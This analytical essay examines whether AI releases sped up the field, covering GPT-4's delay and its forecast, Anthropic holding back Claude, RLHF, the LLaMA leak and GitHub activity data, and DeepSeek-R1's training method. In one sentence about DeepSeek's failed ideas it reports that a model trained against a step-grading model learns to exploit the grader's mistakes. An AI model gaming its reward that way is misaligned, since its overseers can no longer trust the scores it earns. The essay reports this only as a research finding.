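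OpenAI launched GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months and didn't explain how it had weighed a slower race against the other effects of waiting. There are reasonable arguments against waiting, including the benefits to users and the chance that a less careful company would launch first. But readers can't judge whether those arguments were strong enough without a figure for how much acceleration the delay would have prevented.

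### Demand for other companies' products

In a separate evaluation of GPT-4's effect on international stability, OpenAI found that the most likely effect was more demand for competitors' products in other countries. It also listed conditions that could add to acceleration: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, scientists sharing know-how, and existing export-control agreements.

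The first finding is easy to believe because OpenAI didn't offer its services in mainland China, so Chinese customers who wanted something like ChatGPT had to get it from another company. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, and Alibaba followed with a chatbot in April. Ernie Bot came only two days after GPT-4, far too soon to be a response to that model, but it may have been a response to ChatGPT.

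This kind of demand affects where development happens more directly than how fast the frontier moves. A Chinese company that builds a domestic substitute for GPT-4 becomes a competitor and may later develop new methods, but it starts by repeating work OpenAI has already done.

### A forecast that outsiders can't check

OpenAI did not publish which indicators the forecasters used, how many forecasters there were, what probabilities they gave, or by what date the predicted events should have happened. There is also no score of their accuracy. OpenAI called the approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

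Some of these gaps would have been easy to fill, but others are inherent in the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecasters had given Google a 60 per cent chance of launching a comparable model by the end of 2023 if GPT-4 came out in March, and a 40 per cent chance if it came out in September. The delay would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points. After a March launch, anyone could compare the 60 per cent with what Google did, although a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Nobody could check the 40 per cent, or the 20-point difference, because the September launch would never have happened. The best available test is whether the same forecasters did well on many questions whose answers became known, which is why OpenAI chose them by their record.

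A fixed end date also makes it hard to tell a delayed reaction from a smaller one. By the end of 2023, rivals would have had nine and a half months to react to a March launch but only three and a half to react to a September launch. Even if they reacted just as strongly in both cases, the forecasters would correctly predict less activity by December after a September launch. Postponing the reaction by six months is useful if the aim is more time for safety research, but it doesn't prevent the reaction, and "would reduce acceleration" could mean either postponing or preventing it.

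A delay could make the reaction smaller if a similar model came out in the meantime, so that the release was no longer surprising. By March 2023 this was a real possibility.

Secrecy about how OpenAI had built the model didn't remove the effect either. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the details. But it did publish evidence that spending more on computing power pays off predictably. It fitted a curve to the errors of much smaller models:

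L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the error in predicting text, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the error that remains however much computing power the developer uses. The constants a and b describe how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final error by using this curve and smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. An executive deciding whether to pay for a huge training run might care more about that result than about any detail of GPT-4's design. OpenAI and DeepMind had published such curves before, but few companies had shown one holding at this scale.

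### Six months or eight?

OpenAI wrote that, partly because of acceleration risk, it had spent months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. The first version of the document gave eight months, and the current version gives six.

The two figures, eight months and six, describe much the same period. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, six and a half to seven and a half months before the launch, or eight months if August and March are counted in full. When OpenAI changed the figure to six, it added a footnote saying that some safety work had begun earlier, such as tests on versions of the model saved during training. The correction came quickly, as *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), an article from the month of the launch, already quotes six. OpenAI's launch post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, also gives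 six months, and OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* gives "more than 6 months". Six is the better figure, though a little more time passed between training and launch.

The six-month delay before GPT-4's release was not all restraint. Developers routinely spend months fine-tuning and testing a newly trained model, which is awkward to use without that work. OpenAI didn't say how much sooner it could have launched GPT-4 if it had not worried about a race. While it held back GPT-4, partly to avoid a race, it released ChatGPT, which used an older model and set off the reaction at Google.

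### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had its own chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It mentioned as background that it was generally reluctant to speed up AI capabilities. The company said it had begun to offer Claude now that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

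Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on an Indian podcast in 2026 that the company had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, according to NDTV. He also said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports him as saying that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because it held Claude back.

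CSET took the decision seriously because it meant giving up customers, which is harder to fake than a statement about safety. CSET classed the delay as an installment cost, one that a company keeps paying over time, and contrasted it with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to cause.

But a company can make a real sacrifice without achieving much. Anthropic's delay could postpone a race only until somebody else launched a similar product, and OpenAI did so six to nine months after Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic would have spent some of that time preparing Claude for release anyway. The delay may have achieved even less if OpenAI heard about Claude and this encouraged it to launch, as some people in AI safety suspect. On the other hand, launching Claude in the summer of 2022, when GPT-4 was almost ready, might have started the same race several months sooner. That would have sped up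 the whole industry by a few months, if people had been as excited by a product from a company few of them had heard of.

Anthropic opened Claude to customers on 14 March 2023, the day that OpenAI launched GPT-4. A year later it released Claude 3, and said that the most capable version beat rival models on most of the common tests. Some people objected because they had understood that Anthropic was committed to staying behind the frontier. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum post, considers what would happen if the release led OpenAI to launch its next model three months earlier. OpenAI would need a model better than Claude 3, so it would probably cut the time from safety testing and product development rather than from training. The post treats this as tolerable for the next model but more worrying as a precedent for later, more dangerous ones.

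In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is the same as the doubt about 2022: waiting does little good if someone else has a substitute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had always neglected the everyday harms of chatbots, and was now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

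### Did a safety technique start the boom?

People in AI safety also argue about whether their own field made ChatGPT possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people like. In OpenAI's description of how it applied RLHF to GPT-4, workers first write examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Workers then rank several of the model's answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the second model scores the first model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to raise the score.

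Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this technique in 2017, when Paul Christiano, the lead author, was working on AI safety at OpenAI. They wanted to teach an AI system goals that nobody could easily write down. Five years later, the technique helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use.

Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought it had done little to speed up AI and that safety researchers had needed it as a foundation for harder problems. He argued that simpler methods, such as imitation alone, could do much of the same job, and that companies would have had strong reasons to invent the technique themselves as models became more valuable. He also argued that holding it back could do harm, because people would keep underestimating what the models could do and be surprised more abruptly later.

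His critics pointed out that ChatGPT had brought AI an enormous amount of attention and money in the weeks just before he wrote. They argued that without human feedback it would have been too erratic to catch on, and that even if a boom was bound to happen eventually, it could have come later. Both sides were relying on judgement about what would have happened without the technique, and nobody had measured how many months, if any, it had brought the boom forward.

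In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This was a large gain in usefulness for very little computing power. But in the same experiments, carefully written instructions also improved GPT-3's answers, training it to imitate human-written answers improved them more, and human feedback improved them further. A chatbot trained by imitation alone would therefore have been worse than ChatGPT but much better than GPT-3.

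OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training with human feedback, so its exam ability appeared to come from pre-training. This supports Christiano in one respect, since the technique did not make the model much more knowledgeable. It doesn't answer his critics, who were talking about what made people want to use the model. A footnote in the system card slightly supports the critics. Even the outside experts OpenAI hired to find flaws had trouble using the raw model, and they worked instead with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions.

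The strongest evidence for Christiano's view is that other laboratories had the same kind of system. Anthropic published a paper on training an assistant with human feedback in April 2022, and DeepMind described an assistant trained this way in September. If OpenAI had never built ChatGPT, somebody could have launched a similar chatbot within a year or so. But the argument is about the technique, not ChatGPT. Both laboratories were building on the 2017 research, and several of Anthropic's researchers had worked on it or its successors at OpenAI, so their systems don't show how long the field would have taken to find the method if nobody in AI safety had been looking for it.

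### What later safety documents measure

No system card or safety framework from 2025 or 2026 seems to contain a forecast like OpenAI's. Developers now write about how much a model speeds up AI research by the people who use it, especially their own staff, but they don't estimate how much sooner a rival will train its next model because of a launch.

The frameworks do address competitive pressure, but they consider how rivals' releases affect the developer's own safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2023, OpenAI had worried that its own launch would lower other companies' standards.

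Leading developers have also begun to keep their strongest models from the general public for fear that people will use them for cyberattacks or dangerous biology, according to a TIME article summarised in CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026). A model that only selected customers can use is also harder for the public to get excited about and for rivals to learn from, but the companies have not presented their restrictions as a way to slow a race.

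## LLaMA, 2023: research activity after model weights became available

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers. ChatGPT, released less than three months earlier, was a finished chatbot that ran on OpenAI's servers. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the LLaMA models came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. People in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for access. Meta decided each application separately, and its licence ruled out commercial use.

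LLaMA was unusually capable for its size. Meta trained it on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, three to five times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. The year before, DeepMind had recommended training smaller models on more text. The LLaMA paper claimed that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single chip (quoted in Willison, 2023). A university group that couldn't run Meta's earlier OPT-175B could therefore experiment on a better model with one machine.

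### The leak and the first five weeks

On 3 March, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that this was only a week after Meta had started taking applications. The access controls may have been loose anyway, since Reddit users claimed that Meta had granted access without much questioning, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

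The leak makes it harder to tell what effect Meta's decision had. If Meta had kept control of the weights, academics could still have applied for them, but hobbyists and most companies would have had to wait. In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed commercial use. The leak therefore brought general access forward by about four and a half months, or by more if it helped persuade Meta to release Llama 2 so widely.

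LLaMA could continue a passage of text but had not been trained to follow instructions. Within weeks of its release, Stanford researchers fine-tuned it to do so on about 52,000 examples of instructions and answers written by one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They needed both Meta's weights and OpenAI's hosted model to make the result, called Alpaca. Another academic team made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

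The Vicuna team asked GPT-4 to grade the answers of several models, with ChatGPT's score set at 100 per cent. In the chart that Willison described, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68 per cent, Alpaca 76 and Vicuna 92, one point behind Google's Bard. The chart's labels place Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca. These intervals are too short, because Vicuna's announcement is dated 30 March, nearly five weeks after LLaMA's.

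The grades are another model's ratings of the answers. LLaMA scored low partly because it had not been trained for conversation, and Vicuna improved on it by imitating ChatGPT. OpenAI already knew how to do what these teams did, so their work narrowed the gap with OpenAI without advancing the state of the art. Meta had invited applications from institutions like Stanford, so Alpaca would probably have appeared without the leak. Independent programmers are more likely to have depended on the leak.

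A leaked Google memo, published by SemiAnalysis, described a "tremendous outpouring of innovation" with only days between major developments. Manson's *LLaMA Timeline* reproduces the memo's list of events, in which the leak of LLaMA's weights is the turning point. Within about a month, people had made versions of LLaMA that used less memory, handled images or learned from human feedback. The Google employee who wrote the memo recommended that the company treat small models as more than an afterthought. If Google took the advice, LLaMA affected research at a leading developer, but the memo doesn't show whether it did.

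### What researchers do with weights

Researchers could already send questions to GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so the weights mattered only for work that hosted access didn't allow. To find out what that work was, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for CSET, chose eight families of open models. They took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract, and read about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024. In 258 cases the researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. (Some papers used two families, so there were 242 distinct papers.)

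| Use | Share of papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Training open models on chemistry data until one beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Tracing how parts of the network contribute to a prediction |
| Compression | 27% | Cutting a model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion |
| Other modification | 16% | Editing a few layers so that a model better resists attempts to bypass its safeguards |
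| Continued pre-training | 8% | Teaching GPT-2 Spanish from a large collection of text |
| Combination | 8% | Joining an image model to a language model to draft reports on chest X-rays |
| Hardware tests | 1% | Running a compressed model on a phone |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many papers involved several uses. For comparison, Miller and her co-authors reviewed papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3. All of that research involved prompting the models and studying their replies, and none of it involved fine-tuning.

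Developers who sell fine-tuning on their own servers limit what customers can do. By June 2025, OpenAI let customers upload at most 512 megabytes of training data, half of what it had allowed earlier in the study. Customers could choose a few settings and track the error, but they couldn't see which weights had changed or try a new training method. A separate search found only eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed model through such a service. However, customers of these services don't need their own chips and can start from a stronger model.

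Much of the work in the table applies existing capabilities to a new subject or language. Two cases come closer to indirect acceleration because they made later research cheaper. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to develop prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task without updating most of its weights. Miller and colleagues found that other papers had cited it more than 4,000 times. In 2022, other university researchers modified GPT-2 to test Flash attention, a way of processing long texts with less memory and computation. At least seven other papers in the sample used it, and it can save money for anyone training this kind of model, including the leading laboratories.

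Both methods might well have existed without OpenAI's release. GPT-2 was small enough for graduate students to reproduce in 2019, and testing a general method doesn't require a particular company's weights. Open weights probably saved these researchers some time and gave them a standard model for comparing results. The saving was much larger with LLaMA, which hardly any university could have afforded to train.

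### Counting contributions on GitHub

*Position* (2025), which argues that frontier developers should have to release small versions of their models, counts about 15,800 citations of the original LLaMA paper, more than for any other AI paper of 2023. It also counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used LLaMA's descendants. Its description of the release as a natural experiment goes too far, because the paper offers no comparison group and many of the researchers would have used another model if LLaMA had not existed.

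Habibi did have a comparison group. He measured weekly activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The contributions GitHub counts are mainly changes to code, but they also include reviews of other people's changes and reports of problems.

To find language-model researchers, he started with about 108,000 AI papers that had official code on GitHub. He trained a model to pick out the papers about language models, using a separate set of 20,000 papers labelled by two larger commercial language models. He then collected the people who had contributed to the selected papers' code. After he removed Meta's employees and anyone with no contributions before the release, about 6,400 remained. He compared them with about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects outside AI, such as the Go programming language and the Godot game engine.

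He tracked both groups for 21 weeks. For each person and week, he calculated

relative change = (contributions that week − average before the release) ÷ average before the release

Someone whose average rose from four contributions a week to six would score 0.5, a 50 per cent increase. Habibi averaged these scores within each group and took the difference between the groups.

In the first seven days after Meta's announcement, the researchers' activity fell sharply relative to the comparison group. It then rose for five or six weeks and levelled off. Excluding the first week, he estimated that activity rose by 120 per cent. He summarised the estimates from his other methods and periods as 40 to 140 per cent, although the lowest was 34. The table gives his main results.

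| Change after the release | All researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of individual percentage changes | +120% | +135% | +89% |
| Extra contributions per person per week | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Poisson regression estimate | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Extra public code changes per person per week | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.27 (not significant) |

Public code changes rose about half as much as all contributions. The increase among industry researchers could easily be due to chance. Companies often work in private, so they may have published little of the extra work.

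### A rise of 120 per cent or 13?

Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts, is used here to estimate how many times larger the researchers' activity became. Habibi's table doesn't show whether 1.13 is that ratio or its natural logarithm. Activity rose by 13 per cent if it is the ratio, but roughly tripled if it is the logarithm.

The figures are almost certainly ratios, so the researchers' total activity rose by about 13 per cent. The increase was 0.78 contributions a week, so they would otherwise have made about six a week. If their activity had tripled, they would otherwise have made about one every three weeks, which is very little for people who write code as part of their job.

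That is compatible with the 120 per cent figure. Suppose one person made a single contribution in the eight weeks before the release, or 0.125 a week, and another made 20 a week. After the release, the first makes 1 a week and the second makes 21. Their individual rates rise by 700 and 5 per cent, an average of about 350 per cent, but their combined output rises by only 9 per cent, from 20.125 to 22 a week.

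An average of percentage changes gives each person equal weight, so people who had done almost nothing before can dominate it. Habibi chose it because raw counts give more weight to the most active users. That concern is fair when measuring how many people responded, but the total is a better guide to the pace of research.

The short period before the release makes the problem worse. The 21 weeks include the announcement week and at least 12 weeks after it, so each person's earlier average covers at most eight weeks. Academics who work in bursts between papers will often have had a quiet spell in that period, and their return to normal then looks like a very large increase. The comparison group corrects for this only if its members work equally unevenly.

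### Other reasons for activity to rise

Habibi thought that the researchers contributed less in the first week because they were trying out LLaMA. But only approved applicants had the weights until they leaked on 3 March, and it's hard to see how those applicants could account for a large fall among 6,400 people. The dip suggests that something else was affecting the researchers' activity at the time. The later rise, however, began almost exactly when everyone could download the weights, as one would expect if the leak had caused it.

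The researchers' activity was already rising relative to the comparison group before LLaMA came out, as ChatGPT drew people and money into the field. Habibi tried to allow for this by giving each group its own straight-line trend, which raised the estimate from 120 to 134 per cent. This is a poor check, because he also dropped the adjustment for week-to-week changes common to both groups. A better check weighted the comparison group to match the researchers' earlier activity more closely, and gave 111 per cent.

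OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March, in the middle of the rise. Habibi's check using only the days before that launch covers just 11 days of activity once the first week is removed. It gave increases of 34 per cent without the separate trends and 62 per cent with them, and his daily chart shows no jump when GPT-4 appeared. But these results don't rule out an effect from another event of those weeks. On 1 March OpenAI began selling developers access to the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models. That also gave language-model researchers something new to build on, and because the leak came only two days later, no choice of dates can separate the two effects.

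The sample also has a selection problem similar to the one with the Kinect outsiders. The list of papers ran to January 2024, so a doctoral student who started a language-model project in March 2023 and published it in the autumn counts as a language-model researcher. That student would have been busy on GitHub in the spring even if LLaMA had not come out. The comparison programmers only had to have been active before the release to be included. The estimates of 13 per cent and 120 are equally exposed to this problem.

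The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out anyone who had made no GitHub contributions in the weeks before the release. In the mouse study, newcomers wrote most of the extra papers. If LLaMA attracted people who had never used GitHub, the estimate doesn't count them.

Habibi acknowledges most of these limits. He treats the study as evidence that an open model can stimulate research, and warns against using it to measure LLaMA's precise effect. Even a precise figure would count contributions, and rewriting a project to run on LLaMA instead of an older model can take hundreds of contributions without producing any new finding.

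The evidence weakly suggests that LLaMA led to more research, but it covers only about three months, which is probably too short to show whether this was a one-off gain or faster growth.

### What else researchers could have used

Ten days after LLaMA's announcement, an article from the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that models only slightly less capable, such as GPT-J, had been available for years. The article was about disinformation, for which a weak model may be good enough. The difference mattered more for research, because GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that EleutherAI released in 2021, was well behind GPT-3, while LLaMA was the first model at GPT-3's level that a small group could easily run.

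Substitutes for LLaMA soon appeared. Around the time Vicuna was released, the chip company Cerebras published GPT-style models with up to 13 billion weights, along with their training data, according to The Next Platform. Their licence, unlike LLaMA's, allowed commercial use. In June, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates began releasing the Falcon models. Llama 2 followed in July, and the French company Mistral released its first model in the autumn.

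These dates allow a rough estimate of how much LLaMA's release helped existing researchers. If it raised their activity by 13 per cent from 3 March, and Falcon would have done the same from the start of June, they gained 13 per cent of about 13 weeks, or slightly under two weeks of their normal work. If they would otherwise have had to wait for Llama 2, the gain would be about two and a half weeks.

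The figures would be larger if LLaMA had prompted the models that followed it, but there is little evidence on whether it did. Falcon's developers may have started before February 2023, but LLaMA's success could have influenced what they released and on what terms. Nobody seems to have established what they would have done without LLaMA.

### Why a company gives its model away

Whether a substitute would have appeared depends partly on why companies open their models at all. Habibi built a mathematical model of the choice. It has many software producers, arranged from those with the most use for a language model (x = 0) to those with the least (x = 1). A producer that runs a model of quality q with k units of computing power earns

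profit = e^(−γx) × (qk)^α − k − P

The first term is what the producer makes from using the model. It shrinks as x rises, at a rate set by γ, and α sets how quickly returns to extra computing power diminish. P is the licence fee, which is zero for an open model. A technology company owns the language model and the producers between 0 and m, so m measures the company's size.

If the company keeps the model closed, it can charge outside producers, but only its own computing power improves the model. If it opens the model, it gives up the fees and outsiders' work improves the model too:

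- closed: next quality = q + ψK
- open: next quality = q + ψK + φK′

K is the company's computing power and K′ is everyone else's, while ψ and φ measure how well each turns into improvements. Habibi sets both ψ and φ to 0.5. Suppose a model has a quality of 100, the company has 4 units of computing power, and outsiders have 10. The model improves to 102 if closed and 107 if open. The company must decide whether the extra 5 points are worth more to its own products than the fees it would give up by opening the model.

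A company with few products of its own prefers to charge fees, while one that owns most of the products has little to gain from outsiders. Companies between these extremes are therefore the most likely to open a model. Meta may be such a company, since it can put a better language model into many products but still accounts for a small share of all possible uses. In 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he didn't expect LLaMA to bring in "a large amount of revenue in the near term". This also weakens the point in *Position* that openness cost Meta no measurable revenue from selling hosted access, because Meta had little such revenue to lose.

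If a company's model is only slightly better than the best open alternative, customers won't pay much for it, so the company opens it. Above a certain lead, the company keeps the model closed and would even benefit from rules that hampered open-source developers. Among 86 real models, those with a 10-point lead on a 100-point test of general knowledge were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be opened. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely than other companies to open a model with the same lead.

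If this is right, profit-seeking companies tend to open a model when another open model is nearly as good, so the releases they find easiest to justify make the least difference to other researchers. LLaMA was further ahead of other open models than most releases are, and Meta at first limited who could get it.

Habibi assumes through φ that outsiders speed up progress, so the model can't show that they do. It also has only one company making the decision, so it leaves out the pressure a company feels when a rival opens a model.

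### Where the researchers were

Open weights could also change who does research, even if the amount of research stays the same. Academics took part in 87 per cent of the papers that Miller and colleagues collected, and companies took part in half. Academics publish more than companies do, so this doesn't prove that they benefited more. Authors at American organisations contributed to about 65 per cent of the papers and authors in China to 38 per cent. Both figures include the 12 per cent that were collaborations between the two countries. No other country exceeded 6 per cent.

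Of the 258 cases, 163 used models from developers based in the United States, 66 in France, 17 in China and 12 in the United Arab Emirates. Far more papers had authors in China than there were cases that used Chinese weights, so at least three in ten papers had an author in China and used a model from another country. American companies' releases were clearly useful to researchers in China, though some of those researchers were working with American colleagues.

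The study included at most 100 papers for each model family, so its counts by country do not measure market share. It also included one Chinese family, Qwen-1.5, that had not met its popularity test. It used only papers published by 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 gave researchers stronger Chinese models to build on. The study cites both models as reasons to repeat the analysis.

### The view from Washington in 2024

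In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, judged in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the companies that make the most advanced models, because few others have the chips and money to compete with them. Meta expected to own 350,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. Even at $20,000 each, Meta's chips would cost $7 billion. The government had asked for $2.6 billion over six years for a shared national computing resource for researchers.

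NTIA expected more competition among companies that build products on a model, and more research by universities and non-profits. It warned that the benefits would be limited if researchers lacked chips or training data, and that relying on open models might weaken the incentive to do expensive research.

LLaMA fits this judgement fairly well. As with OPT-175B, the leading laboratories already had stronger models, so LLaMA could help them mainly through methods that outsiders published. But NTIA's wording now seems too confident, since Epoch AI found a gap of only about four months in 2026. The companies behind the best open models train them on large numbers of chips, so their progress doesn't show that downloading weights is enough to reach the frontier. But it does mean that the open models available to everyone else are much closer to the frontier than OPT-175B was.

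NTIA also noted that openness can deprive a developer of user feedback, a disadvantage that Habibi's equations leave out. A company that runs its model on its own servers can learn from what users ask and how they react. When thousands of groups adapt their own copies of LLaMA, Meta can read the methods they publish but not their users' conversations.

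## DeepSeek-R1, 2025: a published training method, open weights and distillation

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. Anyone could download the weights, modify them and use them commercially. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers and published a paper on how it had trained R1. It did not release the training data, but according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) it shared more about the training process than developers usually do.

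LLaMA had given researchers a good model to work on. R1 came with a method they could apply to other models, so it could speed up their work in more ways. But OpenAI had announced a similar model, o1, four months earlier, and other companies were already trying to match it, so some of the research that followed R1 would have happened anyway.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3, a model with 671 billion weights that it had released in December 2024. Before any further training, V3 solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians.

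DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to scores for its answers. ChatGPT's scores had come from a second model that predicted people's preferences. For R1, DeepSeek mainly used questions in maths, coding and logic that a computer program could mark. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The program gave an answer points for being correct and for separating the reasoning from the conclusion, but did not mark the reasoning itself.

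An algorithm called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, then turned the points into changes to the weights. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced it eleven months before R1. It scores each answer by comparing it with the other answers to the same question:

A = (points for this answer − average points in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its score is about 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the comparison provides no information.

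The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

average over the group of (new probability ÷ old probability) × A − penalty

The old probability is the model's chance of writing a given answer before the adjustment, and the new probability is its chance afterwards. The quantity rises when good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely. The penalty grows as the model becomes more different from an earlier copy of itself. The full formula also limits how much changing the probability of any one answer can raise the quantity, which keeps training stable.

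The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs another network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This network takes up a lot of memory, and its predictions are difficult to make for long reasoning because the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO does not need this network. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a maths test in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore made this kind of training possible with less memory and tuning, but it was not the only method that worked.

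DeepSeek first applied the method to V3 without any human examples of reasoning. After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9 per cent of the AIME problems. Its answers had grown much longer, and it had begun to check its work and try other approaches. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

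R1 itself needed more stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. It then combined the model's best answers with other material and fine-tuned on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. These stages mostly made the model useful for everyday work. They raised the AIME score by only two points, to 79.8 per cent, but raised the score on a code-editing test from 12 to 53.

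The company put the cost of all this at $294,000, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour. The figure excludes V3, which cost about $5.6 million to train, and earlier experiments on a smaller model. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* points out that the January paper had no cost figures and that DeepSeek supplied them for *Nature*'s peer review. The $294,000 figure therefore did not prompt the rush to copy R1 in January.

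### What o1 had shown and what R1 added

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 per cent of the AIME problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o, the company's main general model, solved 9 per cent. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning and reported that o1 kept improving with more training and more time to think.

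Those facts were useful to rivals because they showed that reasoning models worked and that spending more on them would probably be worthwhile. But OpenAI published neither the weights nor the algorithm, and it showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Its stated reasons for withholding the reasoning included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable.

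R1 showed that a fairly simple method was enough. DeepSeek also described two more complicated ideas that had failed. One was to train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, but steps are hard to define, and the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. The other was tree search, which Google DeepMind had used to play Go. It breaks an answer into parts and explores many continuations, but a text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go. Reports like these can save other researchers from trying the same ideas.

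DeepSeek also reported that its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, while those with 32 billion or more worked. A group that knew this could avoid spending months on a model that was too small.

Parts of the method were already public. The GRPO paper was out, and in November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, had released models that it trained partly by rewarding answers a program could check. In the same week as R1, the Chinese start-up Moonshot published a report on its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. Moonshot also trained its model without tree search or a second model that scores each step, but it did not release the weights.

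### Cheap reproductions

Jiayi Pan and others at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a small reproduction called TinyZero within a week of R1's release. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to test and revise its guesses, and the computing cost about $30. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released.

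Others built on R1's smaller models. A Berkeley team made DeepScaleR by training the smallest, which has 1.5 billion weights, with more reinforcement learning, raising its AIME score from about 29 to 43 per cent. The Open-RS3 project did something similar with far less computing. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the reported costs of both.

The method also spread to other subjects. *Rec-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model for recommendation systems. After 210 seconds of training on two chips, at a cost of $0.48, the model matched one that the researchers had fine-tuned on data from GPT-4o for $15.60.

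| Project | Published | Cost of training | What it took from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | January 2025 | About $30 | The method |
| s1 | January 2025 | About 7 chip-hours | Nothing essential |
| DeepScaleR | February 2025 | 3,800 chip-hours, about $4,500 | The method and a small model |
| *Rec-R1* | March 2025 | $0.48 | The method |
| Open-RS3 | April 2025 | 96 chip-hours | The method and a small model |

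The projects used different chips, so the hours aren't directly comparable. The figures also leave out the cost of the original models, staff and failed runs.

s1 could have appeared on the same day if DeepSeek had released nothing, because the reasoning used to train it came from a Google model that showed its reasoning to users. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with this worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model did better than an early version of o1 on some competition maths.

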